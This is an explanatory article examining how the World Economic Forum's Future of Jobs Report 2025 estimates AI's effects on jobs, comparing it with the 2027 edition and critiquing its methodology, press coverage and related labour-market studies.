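# What the World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs Report 2025 says about AI

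## How does the report turn employers' answers into job numbers?

The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, has published the *Future of Jobs Report* about every two years since 2016. The report describes how large employers expect jobs and skills to change over the next five years. The fifth edition, the *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, came out on 7 January 2025. It estimates that the world will gain 170 million new jobs and lose 92 million existing jobs by 2030, and it divides these changes among their causes, including AI. A newer edition, *The Future of Jobs Report 2027*, came out on 3 December 2026 and covers 2027 to 2032. Later sections compare the two editions' findings on AI.

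The Forum surveyed employers about what they expected to happen to particular job roles. To calculate the job numbers, it averaged the answers for each role and multiplied the averages by official estimates of how many people hold such jobs.

### The survey

The Forum received 1,043 responses from companies that together employ more than 14.1 million people, an average of about 13,500 each. The companies span 55 economies and 22 industry clusters. Chief executives and heads of personnel, training and strategy filled in the questionnaire, which had 38 questions in five parts, covering business trends, occupations, skills, workforce practices, and the division of work between people and technology.

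The World Economic Forum explains in the methodology appendix that it distributed the survey through its own network and partner organisations, including the Confederation of Indian Industry, Waseda University in Japan and the Bahrain Economic Development Board. It asked the partners to approach the largest national and multinational companies, and set a threshold of 500 employees. More than half of the companies that answered operate in more than one economy. The Forum acknowledges that the survey does not cover small enterprises or informal work.

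The sample is therefore not a random draw from the world's employers, or even from its large ones, so the results have no ordinary margin of error. Most of the report's percentages are plain shares of respondents, so a company with 600 staff counts as much as one with 60,000. Each company could also list up to ten economies and three industries where it operates. One multinational's answer may count in the results for ten countries, which probably makes the differences between countries smaller than they would be if each country had its own respondents.

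The World Economic Forum surveyed employers in 2024, but it gives the dates as May to September in one passage of the appendix, May to August in another, and "late 2024" in the introduction. On any of these dates, the large companies that answered knew ChatGPT and similar chatbots but had not yet seen the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, which can carry out long series of tasks with little supervision.

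### The AI category

The survey asked about nine technologies, one of which was "AI and information processing technologies". The other eight covered biotechnology, computer chips, energy, new materials, quantum technology and encryption, robots, satellites, and sensors and lasers. The survey did not ask separately about generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code.

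Of the employers surveyed, 86% expected AI and information processing technologies to transform their business by 2030. Robots and autonomous systems came next, at 58%. The World Economic Forum comes closest to defining the AI category in a chart of job effects, where it adds "big data, VR, AR etc." to the label (VR and AR are virtual and augmented reality). A company that planned to train its mechanics with virtual reality headsets, or to buy better software for analysing sales data, could reasonably have ticked this box without thinking of chatbots. The 86% figure therefore covers more than generative AI, though a reader can easily miss this because the Forum follows the figure with several paragraphs on generative AI.

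The AI category is also narrower than some readers might assume, because the survey lists robots and "broadening digital access" separately. The Forum treats digital access as a macrotrend, its word for a broad force that changes businesses. Suppose a bank closes branches because its customers now use an app that answers their questions automatically. The bank might attribute this to digital access, AI, or both, and another bank in the same position might answer differently.

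### From answers to growth rates

For the questions on jobs, employers chose from a list of roles that the Forum adapted from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's classification of occupations. Each employer could place up to five roles in each of four groups:

- main roles that it expected to grow over the next five years
- main roles that it expected to decline
- main roles that it expected to stay stable
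- roles that were still small but strategically important, and that it expected to grow

The employer then stated what share of its current workforce was in each group, and estimated how much the growing group would grow and the declining group would shrink. As the Forum describes it, each estimate applies to a whole group rather than a single role. If so, a retailer that listed cashiers, data entry clerks and graphic designers as declining gave one rate for all three, so its figure for graphic designers partly reflects what it expected for cashiers.

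Next the Forum worked out averages for each role. It took the simple mean of the growth rates from employers who expected the role to grow, and the simple mean of the rates of decline from those who expected it to shrink. Employers who called the role stable counted as zero. It then combined these averages using weights that add up to 1:

net growth = (weight of growing × mean growth) − (weight of shrinking × mean decline)

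churn = (weight of growing × mean growth) + (weight of shrinking × mean decline)

Churn is the number of jobs created plus the number displaced, as a share of the jobs that existed at the start. It doesn't count people who change employers for personal reasons.

| Outlook for the role | Weight | Mean expected change | Contribution to net growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 0.3 | +20% | +6 points |
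| Shrinking | 0.5 | −30% | −15 points |
| Stable | 0.2 | 0% | 0 points |

Net growth is 6% − 15% = −9%, and churn is 6% + 15% = 21%. If 10 million employees hold this role today, the method gives 0.6 million jobs created and 1.5 million displaced, which leaves 9.1 million.

Both creation and displacement occur here within one occupation, because some employers expect to need more of these workers and others fewer. The figures could reflect real differences, with some companies expanding while others cut back, or they could reflect disagreement among employers who face the same prospects. For example, if half of employers expected a role to grow by 10% and half expected it to shrink by 10%, equal weights would give a net change of zero and a churn of 10%, even if every employer ended up with the same number of workers as before.

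The appendix is unclear about what the weights are. In one half of a sentence, the Forum refers to "the number of respondents who consider this role as growing and stable", which suggests a count of employers (and omits those who consider it declining, presumably by mistake). In the other half, it refers to "total workforce shares across all anticipated states", which suggests that employers with more of their staff in the relevant group count for more. The choice can reverse a result. Suppose the weights in the table are counts of ten employers, of whom three expect growth, five expect decline and two expect no change. Suppose also that the three expecting growth have 60% of the workforce weight, the five expecting decline have 30% and the other two have 10%. With workforce weights, net growth becomes 12 − 9 = +3%, and the 10 million jobs become 10.3 million instead of 9.1 million. Churn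 stays at 21%. An outsider cannot recompute the Forum's figures without knowing which weights it used.

### From growth rates to jobs

The Forum turned percentages into numbers of jobs by multiplying each role's net growth rate by the number of people employed in that role. The employment numbers were estimates from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour.

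The ILO figures that the Forum used are for broad occupational groups, such as information technology professionals, which includes software developers, web developers and database specialists. The survey's list is much finer, with separate entries for big data specialists, blockchain developers, and AI and machine learning specialists. The Forum matched the two lists by extending a conversion table from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, but the appendix contains no rule for dividing a broad group's employees among the finer roles. The starting numbers are therefore least certain for new technical occupations, which are also the ones employers expect to grow fastest.

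The ILO's data on employment by occupation do not include China, so the Forum scaled up the figures with a multiplier based on China's share of world employment. This raises the ILO total from 2.18 billion employees to 2.76 billion, or by about 27%. The method assumes that China's mix of occupations matches the global pattern. If factory workers make up a larger share of employment in China than in the rest of the world, the estimates will be too low for factory workers and too high for some other occupations.

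The Forum also applies its survey results to small firms, which the survey did not cover. It multiplies its survey averages by ILO counts of employees in businesses of every size, and so assumes that a shop with eight staff will change its workforce in the same proportion as a supermarket chain. Small firms may adopt new technology later, or lack the money to retrain anyone.

### The totals and their base

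Across all roles, the calculation gives 170 million jobs created and 92 million displaced between 2025 and 2030, a net gain of 78 million. These totals cover every cause of change the Forum considers, from ageing populations to trade restrictions. The report estimates AI's share separately, using the trends that employers named as reasons for each role's growth or decline.

The Forum expresses the totals as 14%, 8% and 7% of "today's total employment", but it calculates these percentages from the 1.18 billion employees in roles for which the survey produced enough data. The ILO data, after the adjustment for China, include another 1.58 billion employees, who work in roles that too few employers mentioned. In its chapter on jobs, the Forum warns that readers should not treat results for this subset as comprehensive.

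| | Millions of jobs | Share of 1.18 billion employees in covered roles | Share of all 2.76 billion employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created | 170 | 14.4% | 6.2% |
| Displaced | 92 | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Net growth | 78 | 6.6% | 2.8% |
| Churn | 262 | 22.2% | 9.5% |

(The unrounded figures also explain why the Forum's 14% minus 8% comes to 7%.) The last column shows that the Forum has no estimate for more than half of the employees in its own source. It would be a better forecast only if nothing changed in the roles without data, and there is no reason to expect that. Web developers, software testers, and writers and authors are on the survey's list of roles but not among those with published results, although it would be especially useful to know what employers in these occupations expected of AI. The appendix does not state how many answers a role needed for its results to be published.

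The base figure of 2.76 billion also excludes people who work for themselves, including most of the world's small farmers. The Forum chose data on employees over data on all employment, reasoning that the companies in its survey have formal staff.

The Forum nevertheless expects the largest gain of any role to be among "farmworkers, labourers, and other agricultural workers", with 35 million more jobs by 2030. That is 45% of the whole net increase of 78 million. The gain is so large because the occupation already has more than 200 million workers. Its growth rate would be about 17% at most, far below the rates for big data or AI specialists. Without farmworkers, the net gain would be 43 million jobs, or between 4% and 5% of the remaining employees. The Forum attributes the growth in farm jobs mainly to efforts to cut carbon emissions and adapt to climate change, and to a lesser extent to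 digital access and the cost of living.

Two years later the estimate had fallen by about two thirds. Gibson (2026), in *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs*, reported that employers in the 2027 edition expect 12 million more agricultural workers by 2032. That is still the largest gain of any occupation, but only 13% of the net total. The newer edition has different respondents, covers a later five-year period and may define the occupation differently. Any of these could account for more of the drop than a change in farming itself. The net total rose only from 78 million to 89 million between the two editions, but its makeup changed considerably, with jobs outside farming rising from 43 million to 77 million.

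Small errors in the growth rate for farmworkers also matter because the occupation is so large. A change of one percentage point moves the world total by over 2 million jobs, about as much as the entire net gain the Forum attributes to AI.

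## How many jobs does the report expect AI to create and displace?

The World Economic Forum estimates that AI will create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million between 2025 and 2030. The net gain before rounding is 1.8 million, or about 0.15% of the 1.18 billion jobs that the estimates cover. This change is small, although 86% of employers expected AI to transform their business. The share was 96% among companies operating in Argentina, but the percentages in that country's profile are consistent with a sample of only 23 companies, so the share would have been about the world average if two of them had answered differently.

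The high percentage and the small number of jobs are compatible because the question about transformation did not ask about staff numbers. A bank that gives every employee a chatbot without changing its staff numbers counts towards the 86% but does not affect the job figures. Conversely, only 24% of employers expected growing working-age populations to transform their business, yet the Forum credits this trend with a net gain of 9.1 million jobs.

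### AI compared with other trends

The survey covered 21 trends, made up of the nine technologies and 12 macrotrends. The Forum gives the net change in jobs for each trend, and separate figures for jobs created and displaced for some.

| Trend | Employers who expect it to transform their business | Jobs created (millions) | Jobs displaced (millions) | Net change (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
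| Broadening digital access | 60% | 19 | 9 | +9.9 |
| Ageing and declining working-age populations | 40% | 11 | 7 | +3.8 |
| AI and information processing technologies | 86% | 11 | 9 | +1.8 |
| Rising cost of living | 50% | 4 | 3 | +0.8 |
| Slower economic growth | 42% | 2 | 3 | −1.6 |
| Robots and autonomous systems | 58% | not stated | not stated | −4.8 |

The report expects robots to cause the largest net job loss of any trend, although it expects AI to displace more jobs. AI also creates 11 million jobs, while robots would create fewer than 5 million if the other figures are right. Employers may have found it hard to separate the two. A company that plans to use driverless trucks could reasonably name either AI or autonomous systems as the reason it will need fewer drivers. Together, AI and robots have a net effect of −3 million jobs, so the small net gain for AI depends on which changes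 employers attributed to AI and which to robots.

Eight of the nine technologies in the 2025 edition are still expected to add more jobs than they displace, with robots the exception. But seven of those eight add a net 1 million jobs or fewer, and all nine together add only 0.2 million.

### How the Forum divides jobs among trends

Employers who expected a role to grow or decline also named the trends responsible. The World Economic Forum explains in the appendix that it weighted these answers and used them to attribute a share of each role's gains and losses to each trend. For example, if 1 million bank teller jobs disappeared and the employers' answers gave a weight of 50% to digital access, 30% to AI and 20% to robots, the Forum would attribute 300,000 of the lost jobs to AI. The Forum does not explain in the appendix how it set the weights.

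The Forum also made two adjustments to reduce the effect of chance in the survey data. If fewer than three respondents had linked a trend to a role, it removed the link and classed the jobs as unexplained. It also limited the jobs any one trend could create or displace in any one role to 1.61 million created and 872,000 displaced, the 99th and 1st percentiles of all the combinations of trend and role.

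After these adjustments, the trends no longer add up to the Forum's totals. The 21 net figures sum to 41.7 million jobs, about 36 million short of the Forum's net total of 78 million. Farming could account for most of the shortfall. The limit is a number of jobs rather than a percentage, so it has the most effect on the largest occupations. The Forum attributes the gain of 35 million farmworkers to four trends, but under the limit those trends can explain at most 6.4 million of the new jobs.

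The Forum expects AI to create 11 million jobs, about 6% of the 170 million new jobs it expects from all causes, and to displace 9 million, about 10% of the 92 million it expects to be displaced. Both shares are probably lower than employers' answers implied, because the adjustments can only reduce the number of jobs attributed to a trend. At least 36 million of the new jobs aren't attributed to any trend, and AI accounts for at least 8% of the rest.

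The limits could also affect whether AI's net figure is positive. Suppose 10 million cashier jobs disappear and employers attribute a fifth of the loss, or 2 million jobs, to AI. The Forum would count only 872,000 of them. The uncounted 1.1 million would equal more than half of AI's net gain of 1.8 million. Since the limit on gains is nearly twice the limit on losses, the method may make AI look better for employment than the employers' answers would without the limits. It could have the opposite effect if AI's largest contributions were to growing roles. The Forum has not published the figures without the limits, and the net gain is too close to zero to show whether employers expect AI to add jobs on balance.

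### Which roles AI affects

AI is among the three main reasons for growth in all ten of the fastest-growing roles. In order of growth rate, these are:

1. big data specialists
2. fintech engineers, who build financial software
3. AI and machine learning specialists
4. software and applications developers
5. security management specialists
6. data warehousing specialists
7. autonomous and electric vehicle specialists
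8. designers of user interfaces
9. drivers of light trucks and delivery vehicles
10. specialists in the internet of things, meaning everyday devices connected to the internet

Some of the 11 million jobs are not technical. Employers named AI as a reason to hire delivery drivers, for example, perhaps because they expect it to increase online shopping, though the Forum doesn't explain why. The 11 million also leaves out some new jobs for AI specialists, because employers named the rising cost of living as another reason to hire these specialists, presumably hoping that AI will cut costs.

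Being one of the top three reasons for a role's growth or decline doesn't show how many jobs AI accounts for, and AI usually shares the top three with digital access and robots. Digital access is a top-three reason for nine of the ten fastest-growing roles, and robots are for seven. Among the ten fastest-declining roles and the ten losing the most jobs, the top three reasons were digital access, AI and robots for every role except printing workers and building cleaners.

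Most of the fastest-declining roles are clerical. Postal clerks come first, followed by bank tellers, data entry clerks, cashiers and administrative assistants. Many of these jobs were already vulnerable to older technology, such as banking apps without AI. The survey shows that employers connect AI with the decline of clerical work, but it is much weaker evidence of how much of the decline AI causes.

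AI matters less in the occupations that gain the most jobs. Among these, the three technology trends stand out as causes of growth only for delivery drivers, software developers and nurses. Growth in construction worker jobs, also near the top of the list, comes more from climate policy and other trends.

Graphic designers and legal secretaries rank 11th and 14th among the fastest-declining roles, and neither had been near that position in an earlier edition. In the 2023 edition, employers expected moderate growth for graphic designers. The World Economic Forum suggests that the change "may illustrate GenAI's increasing capacity to perform knowledge work". This is plausible for graphic designers, since image generators spread widely between the two surveys. The evidence is weaker for legal secretaries, because the 2023 edition did not include them in its list of growing and declining jobs,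 so there is no earlier forecast to compare. Employers also named digital access as a reason for both declines.

### Headlines that attribute all the jobs to AI

The report expects all trends combined to create 170 million jobs and displace 92 million. Readers often attribute these totals to AI alone, which overstates its part in job creation by a factor of about 15 and its part in displacement by a factor of about 10.

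Some news organisations made this mistake with the 2027 edition, whose totals are 217 million jobs created and 128 million displaced. The headline of *AI to create 217 million jobs, displace 128 million workers by 2032* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, attributes both totals to AI, but the article gives them as the total change that employers expect and mentions AI separately as one of the biggest influences. Free Press Journal's *AI Set To Redraw The Employment Map* has a more careful headline, but puts the same totals directly after the words about AI, and its summary describes the gains and losses as happening "as AI reshapes employment".

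The totals cover five groups of causes: technology, geopolitics, the economy, demographic change, and climate and energy. Attributing them to AI alone distorts the net figure most. Subtracting the numbers in the IANS headline suggests that AI adds 89 million jobs, but the Forum's estimate is 0.4 million. Euronews' *World Economic Forum projects 89 million more jobs by 2032* (2026) correctly describes AI's net effect as close to zero.

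### What changed in the 2027 edition

In the newer edition, AI is the largest cause of both job creation and job displacement. THISDAYLIVE's *WEF* (2026), a Nigerian newspaper article, and CFi.CN's *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (2026), from a Chinese financial site, both give the figures as 19 million jobs created and 18 million displaced by 2032. These rounded figures differ by 1 million, but the World Economic Forum puts the net gain at 0.4 million, so both unrounded figures must be close to 18.5 million.

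| | 2025 edition (2025–2030) | 2027 edition (2027–2032) |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs created by AI | 11 million | 19 million |
| Jobs displaced by AI | 9 million | 18 million |
| Net change from AI | +1.8 million | +0.4 million |
| AI's share of all jobs created | 6% | 9% |
| AI's share of all jobs displaced | 10% | 14% |
| Employers surveyed | 1,043 | more than 1,500 |
| Workers they employ | 14.1 million | more than 24 million |

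Part of the increase comes from wider coverage. The Forum describes the new net gain of 89 million jobs as 6% of current employment, which implies a base of roughly 1.5 billion jobs, compared with 1.18 billion in 2025. If AI's effects had grown only in proportion to the base, AI would now be expected to create about 14 million jobs and displace about 11 million. The new figures are well above that, especially for displacement.

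The remaining increase could mean that employers expect more from AI after two years of rapid progress. It could also come from differences in the sample, which covers 28 industries instead of 22 industry clusters, or from a change in what employers count as AI. THISDAYLIVE quotes the Forum as naming "generative AI and agentic AI" as the largest factor. If the survey used that wording, AI's effect grew even though the category became narrower. Some employers may also have moved jobs from one heading to another. A company that attributed the loss of its cashiers to digital access in 2024 might attribute it to AI today.

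The two editions' figures can't be added together because their periods overlap by three years, from 2027 to 2030. The editions also asked employers different questions about AI. In the older one, 86% expected AI to transform their business, while in the newer one, 60% expected it to affect their organisation's growth. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that interest in AI has fallen, since an employer could expect AI to change how its staff work without expecting it to make the company larger or smaller. CFi.CN conflates the two questions when it reports that 60% of companies expect AI to change their business profoundly.

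Employers now expect nearly all the jobs added by technology to come from technologies other than AI. According to CFi.CN, technology trends produce a net gain of 23 million jobs, with large contributions from cybersecurity and digital infrastructure. AI accounts for only 0.4 million of that gain. The nearest equivalent in the 2025 edition, which combines digital access with the nine technologies, was a net gain of 10.1 million jobs, including 1.8 million from AI.

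The forecasts for individual roles also changed. In the 2025 edition, employers expected the number of AI and machine learning specialists to grow by 82% in five years. The new figure is 38%, although IANS reports 60% for India. Companies may still want to hire as many specialists as before. The profession has probably grown since 2024, so the same number of hires would be a smaller percentage increase.

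Employers now expect the number of web developers to fall by 22% and software testers by 16%. AI systems that write and test code are the obvious explanation, though companies could also be turning to ready-made website builders or moving the work abroad. The 2025 edition published no result for either role, so these forecasts don't show that employers changed their minds about them. Still, they contrast sharply with that edition's forecast for software and applications developers, which it ranked as the fourth fastest-growing role.

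Although AI's net effect on the number of jobs would be near zero, the people in the 18 million displaced jobs may not be able to take the new ones. The Forum identified the roles most similar to each declining role and found that 44% of those similar roles were also in decline. About six in ten of the routes from a declining role to a growing one cross into a different family of occupations, as when an office clerk becomes a nurse.

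## How many employers plan to cut or hire staff because of AI?

In the 2025 edition, 41% of employers planned to reduce their workforce in response to AI by 2030, and 69% planned to hire people who can design AI tools. These percentages come directly from employers' answers about their plans, whereas the Forum calculated its job totals from expected growth rates. Employers could choose several answers, so one company can count towards both figures.

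### The answers

| Planned response to AI, 2025–2030 | Share of employers |
|---|---|
| Retrain existing staff to work better alongside AI | 77% |
| Hire people who can design AI tools and adapt them to the organisation | 69% |
| Hire people who can work better alongside AI | 62% |
| Reorient the organisation towards business opportunities that AI creates | 49% |
| Move people out of jobs that AI will cause to decline and into other roles in the organisation | 47% |
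| Reduce the workforce where AI can replicate people's work | 41% |
| The organisation has low exposure to AI | 12% |

The World Economic Forum describes these as shares of the employers surveyed, which suggests that it asked all of them, not only those that expected AI to transform their business. The last row fits this, because a question only for those companies would not have needed an answer about low exposure. If all 1,043 companies answered, about 430 planned cuts. If no company with low exposure planned cuts, 47% of the others did.

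Low exposure was more common among smaller companies, at 16% of those with fewer than 1,000 employees and 6% of those with more than 50,000. The survey includes very few small firms, so the share planning cuts because of AI is probably lower among employers in general than among the Forum's respondents.

The first six answers add up to 345%, so the average employer chose between three and four of them, and many must have planned both to cut and to hire staff. Suppose the 12 in every 100 employers with low exposure chose nothing else. Of the other 88, 41 planned cuts and 69 planned to hire designers of AI tools. Those add up to 110, so at least 22 employers, more than half of those planning cuts, must have planned both. By the same reasoning, at least 30 of the 41 also planned to retrain staff.

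Of every 100 employers, 41 plan cuts and 47 plan to move staff to other roles. Those add up to 88, so all 41 could be among the 47, or none of them. The published percentages don't show how many employers plan both, which would be useful to know because a company that first looks for other work for its staff is likely to dismiss fewer of them.

In 45 of the 55 economies, retraining was the most common plan among companies based there. In Israel, 80% of employers planned to reorient their business towards AI, compared with 49% worldwide. In the United States, 48% of employers planned cuts, somewhat more than average, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *AI reshapes jobs, but experts say upskilling, not mass layoffs*. The same article reports that Till Leopold, a lead author of the Forum's study, does not see an impending employment crisis in these results.

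### Two figures of 41%, and a third of 40%

The report contains another 41% figure that is easy to mistake for the one about AI. The Forum separately asked employers how they would respond to macrotrends in general, and 41% planned to reduce staff whose skills were becoming less relevant or whose roles were no longer needed. Those cuts could have any cause, including climate policy or a change in what customers buy.

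| Plan | In response to macrotrends in general | In response to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain existing staff | 85% | 77% |
| Hire people with new skills | 70% | 69% (to design AI tools), 62% (to work with AI) |
| Move staff from declining roles to other roles | 51% | 47% |
| Reduce staff | 41% | 41% |

Many employers probably gave both answers, so the two figures for cuts can't simply be added together. The share planning cuts for at least one of the two reasons must be between 41% and 82%, and is probably near the bottom of that range, because a job that AI has taken over is also a role the company no longer needs.

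It is odd that the two figures are equal. Any employer planning cuts because of AI should also have chosen the general answer, and some others should have chosen it for reasons unrelated to AI, so the general figure ought to be higher. Perhaps AI plays some part in nearly every planned reduction. But the answers to the two questions are close in every row of the table, so employers may have described their usual approach to staffing twice, without thinking much about what AI in particular would change.

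The World Economic Forum's summary rounds both figures to 40% and changes the wording of the AI answer. The answer employers chose refers to places where AI can "replicate people's work", but the summary refers to places where AI "can automate tasks", which is a much easier condition to meet. Software that drafts replies to customers automates one of a call-centre worker's tasks, but somebody may still have to check the replies, take the difficult calls and calm angry customers. A reader of the summary could conclude that 40% of employers would cut jobs as soon as AI could do part of the work, which is more than the employers said.

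The press also used the looser wording. *41% of companies worldwide plan to reduce workforces by 2030*, a CNN story republished by the Utah broadcaster KSL, says that AI "is coming for your job" and that employers intend to downsize as it automates certain tasks. The headline also applies the result to companies worldwide, although the story explains that the Forum surveyed large companies.

Even the original wording is ambiguous. "Where AI can replicate people's work" might refer to departments in which AI can already do this, or it might mean "if AI turns out to be able to". An employer could choose this answer if it had already listed posts to remove, or if it would cut staff only once the technology became good enough. AI has improved a great deal since employers answered in 2024, so more of them may now think it can replicate their staff's work.

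### What the 41% leaves out

The Forum did not publish how many jobs these employers planned to cut, and their plans could have very different effects on total staff numbers. For example, a bank with 20,000 employees might plan to close 100 call-centre posts because of AI and hire 150 people to build and run its AI systems, while a translation agency with 600 employees might plan to halve its staff.

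| | Jobs today | Jobs cut | Jobs added | Jobs afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 20,000 | 100 | 150 | 20,050 | +0.25% |
| Translation agency | 600 | 300 | 0 | 300 | −50% |
| Both | 20,600 | 400 | 150 | 20,350 | −1.2% |

Both companies would truthfully say they plan to downsize because of AI, so 100% of employers plan cuts. Together they plan to cut 1.9% of jobs, and after the bank's hiring, total employment falls by only 1.2%. The bank ends up with more staff than before, but this may not help the call-centre workers, because the bank is unlikely to hire them to build AI systems.

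Similarly, in the Forum's own results, 41% of employers planned cuts because of AI, but the 9 million jobs that the Forum expects AI to displace are less than 1% of the jobs its estimates cover. The two results come from different questions and neither can be derived from the other, but they are compatible if most of the planned cuts are small.

Employers' expectations about pay also suggest that many planned cuts are modest. Only 7% of employers expected wages and other compensation to take a smaller share of their revenue by 2030, while 52% expected a larger share. At least 34% of employers must therefore have planned cuts because of AI without expecting that share to fall. If deep cuts were common, more than 7% of employers would probably have expected a smaller share, although some may have planned large cuts and expected to pay the remaining staff much more or spend the savings on expensive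 new specialists.

The timing is also vague, because the question covered 2025 to 2030. An employer that planned to act within months gave the same answer as one that loosely intended to act at the end of the decade.

The answer also does not distinguish between dismissing people and leaving posts empty when people resign or retire. If 8% of a company's staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, it shrinks by about a third in five years without dismissing anyone. Dismissals harm current employees, while leaving posts empty harms people looking for jobs, many of them young. Empty posts are also much harder to see from outside, because companies do not have to announce that they have stopped replacing staff.

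Some of the vacant posts that employers cut may have been impossible to fill anyway. Of the employers surveyed, 42% expected it to become harder to find the people they need by 2030, and 29% expected it to become easier. A hospital that can't recruit enough medical secretaries might use AI to type up its doctors' notes and cut the vacant posts. It could reasonably call this downsizing, though nobody would have lost a job.

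Employers can plan to automate work without planning to cut staff. When asked about macrotrends in general, 73% of employers planned to speed up the automation of processes and tasks, down from 80% in the 2023 edition. 41% planned to reduce staff, so at least 32% planned more automation without staff cuts. These employers may have wanted to produce more with the same number of people, or to free staff for other work.

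### Missing skills as an obstacle to AI

Employers may be unable to carry out these plans if they can't find people who know how to use AI. In the Forum's separate 2024 Executive Opinion Survey of more than 11,000 executives, half said a lack of skills would hinder local businesses in adopting AI.

| Barrier to adopting AI | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| Lack of skills to support adoption | 50% |
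| Lack of vision among managers and leaders | 43% |
| High cost of AI products and services | 29% |
| Products not adapted to local business needs | 24% |
| Complex and costly regulation of AI and data | 21% |
| Lack of demand among consumers | 16% |

The executives were judging businesses around them and perhaps their own, which may explain why so many blamed a lack of vision among managers, a fault people notice more readily in other companies. None of the six published answers mentions AI making mistakes or not doing the job well enough, although this was a common reason for caution in 2024. Some executives who had seen disappointing results may have chosen a lack of skills as the closest answer.

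The result fits the Future of Jobs Survey, in which 63% of employers named skills gaps as an obstacle to transforming their business. These gaps help explain why the three most common responses to AI all involve training or hiring. They are also a reason to doubt that all the hiring will happen. If more than two thirds of large employers look for people who can design AI tools, and such people are scarce, many employers will fail to find them or will have to train their own. The shortage could also delay planned cuts, since a company can't replace people with a system that nobody there knows how to set up.

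The shortage remained in the 2027 edition, in which the World Economic Forum lists AI literacy among the hardest skills to hire for. Tilo (2026), in *1 in 7 workers at risk despite 89m net jobs gain*, reports that only 14% of employers expect the returns on training to exceed its costs within three months. A company under pressure to save money this year may therefore prefer cutting posts to retraining staff, even if it planned to do both.

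### Have employers carried out their plans?

Employment data from 2026 do not show the broad staff cuts that a reader might expect from the 41% figure. They do show signs of trouble for young people in jobs exposed to AI, meaning jobs with many tasks that AI can do or help with.

In the United States, a Stanford study whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is a gap between groups, so it does not mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs.

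The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found a similar pattern in hiring. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others. But the bank found no discernible fall in total headcount. Companies may be hiring older or temporary staff instead, or fewer of their existing staff may be leaving.

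By contrast, a Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics (2026) reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Hiring of young people had fallen in Canada too, but this included jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy alone could produce that result.

The disagreement is therefore about why young people are having difficulty. The American and French studies found that jobs exposed to AI did worse than others, which points towards AI as a cause. But those jobs may also differ in other important ways, such as how much companies overhired during the pandemic. The Canadian result suggests that a general slowdown explains much of the decline there. All three studies could be right about their own countries, and the American study measures how many young people have jobs, while the other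 two measure how many are being hired.

The American and French results are consistent with employers reducing staff mainly by hiring fewer beginners. But none of the studies followed the companies in the Forum's survey, so they can't show how many of the 41% have made cuts, and those companies still have until 2030 to do so.

### Employers' plans in the 2027 edition

In the 2027 edition, 59% of employers plan to redesign jobs, which Gibson says means giving workers different tasks, and 50% plan to move staff from declining roles to growing ones. Gibson adds that a quarter of employers expect to increase permanent hiring. Both Gibson and Tilo report that employers favour redesign and transfers over job cuts, but neither gives the share that plans cuts. If cuts are less common than transfers, that share must be below 50%, which could mean a large fall since the 2025 edition, no change, or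 a small rise.

These plans concern the whole workforce, so they are closer to the 2025 question about macrotrends in general than to the one about AI. Compared with the answers to that general question, the share of employers planning transfers has barely changed, from 51% to 50%. The hiring figures, 70% in 2025 and about 25% in the newer answers, are not directly comparable, because the first covers hiring people with new skills and the second covers increases in permanent hiring. A company that replaces a retiring accountant with a data analyst is hiring someone with new skills, but it is not increasing its permanent hiring, because it would have filled the vacancy anyway.

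Employers do not seem to plan to give up on young workers. When the Forum asked employers which groups were becoming more important to their strategy, 49% named people early in their careers, more than any other group. This is hard to reconcile with the American and French evidence. Employers might value young recruits who already know how to use AI while hiring fewer beginners overall, or they might be describing what they hope to do in five years, when today's experienced staff have begun to retire.

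## How do employers expect AI to change tasks and skills?

The employers surveyed in 2024 estimated that people did 47% of work tasks mainly by themselves, technology did 22%, and the two together did 30%. By 2030, employers expected the three shares to be almost equal. They also expected workers to need new skills, and more of them expected growing use of "AI and big data" than of any other skill.

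### The task shares

| Who does the work | At the time of the survey | By 2030 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly people | 47% | 33% | −14 points |
| People and technology together | 30% | 33% | +3 points |
| Mainly technology | 22% | 34% | +12 points |

(The first column adds up to 99% because of rounding.)

"Technology" here means machines and algorithms of every kind, including assembly robots, cash machines and payroll programs. Most of the 22% probably has nothing to do with generative AI, because few companies had used it for long in 2024. The Forum did not ask how much of the increase employers expected AI to cause, so nobody can attribute the 12 points to AI alone.

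The World Economic Forum presents these figures as shares of tasks, but it asked employers about the "proportion of time spent" across all tasks. The two can differ greatly. If a clerk used to spend 30 hours a month working out wages and a program now does it in a minute, technology has taken over the whole task but accounts for almost none of the time. An employer who took the question literally would report hardly any automation. Most respondents probably gave a general impression instead, since few companies record how their staff and software divide the work.

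### Automation and augmentation

The World Economic Forum attributes 81.5% of the fall in the human share to automation and the rest to augmentation, meaning more work done by people and technology together. It divides technology's gain of about 12 points by the fall in the human share, which is nearly 15 points before rounding. Shared work gains the other nearly 3 points. The rounded figures in the table give a higher result of 12 ÷ 14, or 86%.

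This calculation compares totals and does not follow individual tasks. Suppose that in one company, 15 of every 100 tasks move from people alone to people and technology together, while 12 tasks that were already shared become fully automated. In another company, 12 tasks move from people alone to technology alone, and 3 become shared. In both, tasks done by people alone fall by 15, tasks done by technology alone rise by 12 and shared tasks rise by 3, so the Forum would attribute 80% of the change to automation. But in the first company, people still have a part in every task they used to do alone. The 82% does not show which pattern employers expected.

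The figure varies widely by industry, from 54% in both healthcare and the public sector to 97% in insurance and 146% in oil and gas. It exceeds 100% when the part shared by people and technology shrinks along with the human share. For example, if the human share falls by 10 percentage points and the shared part by 2, technology gains 12 points, which is 120% of the fall in the human share.

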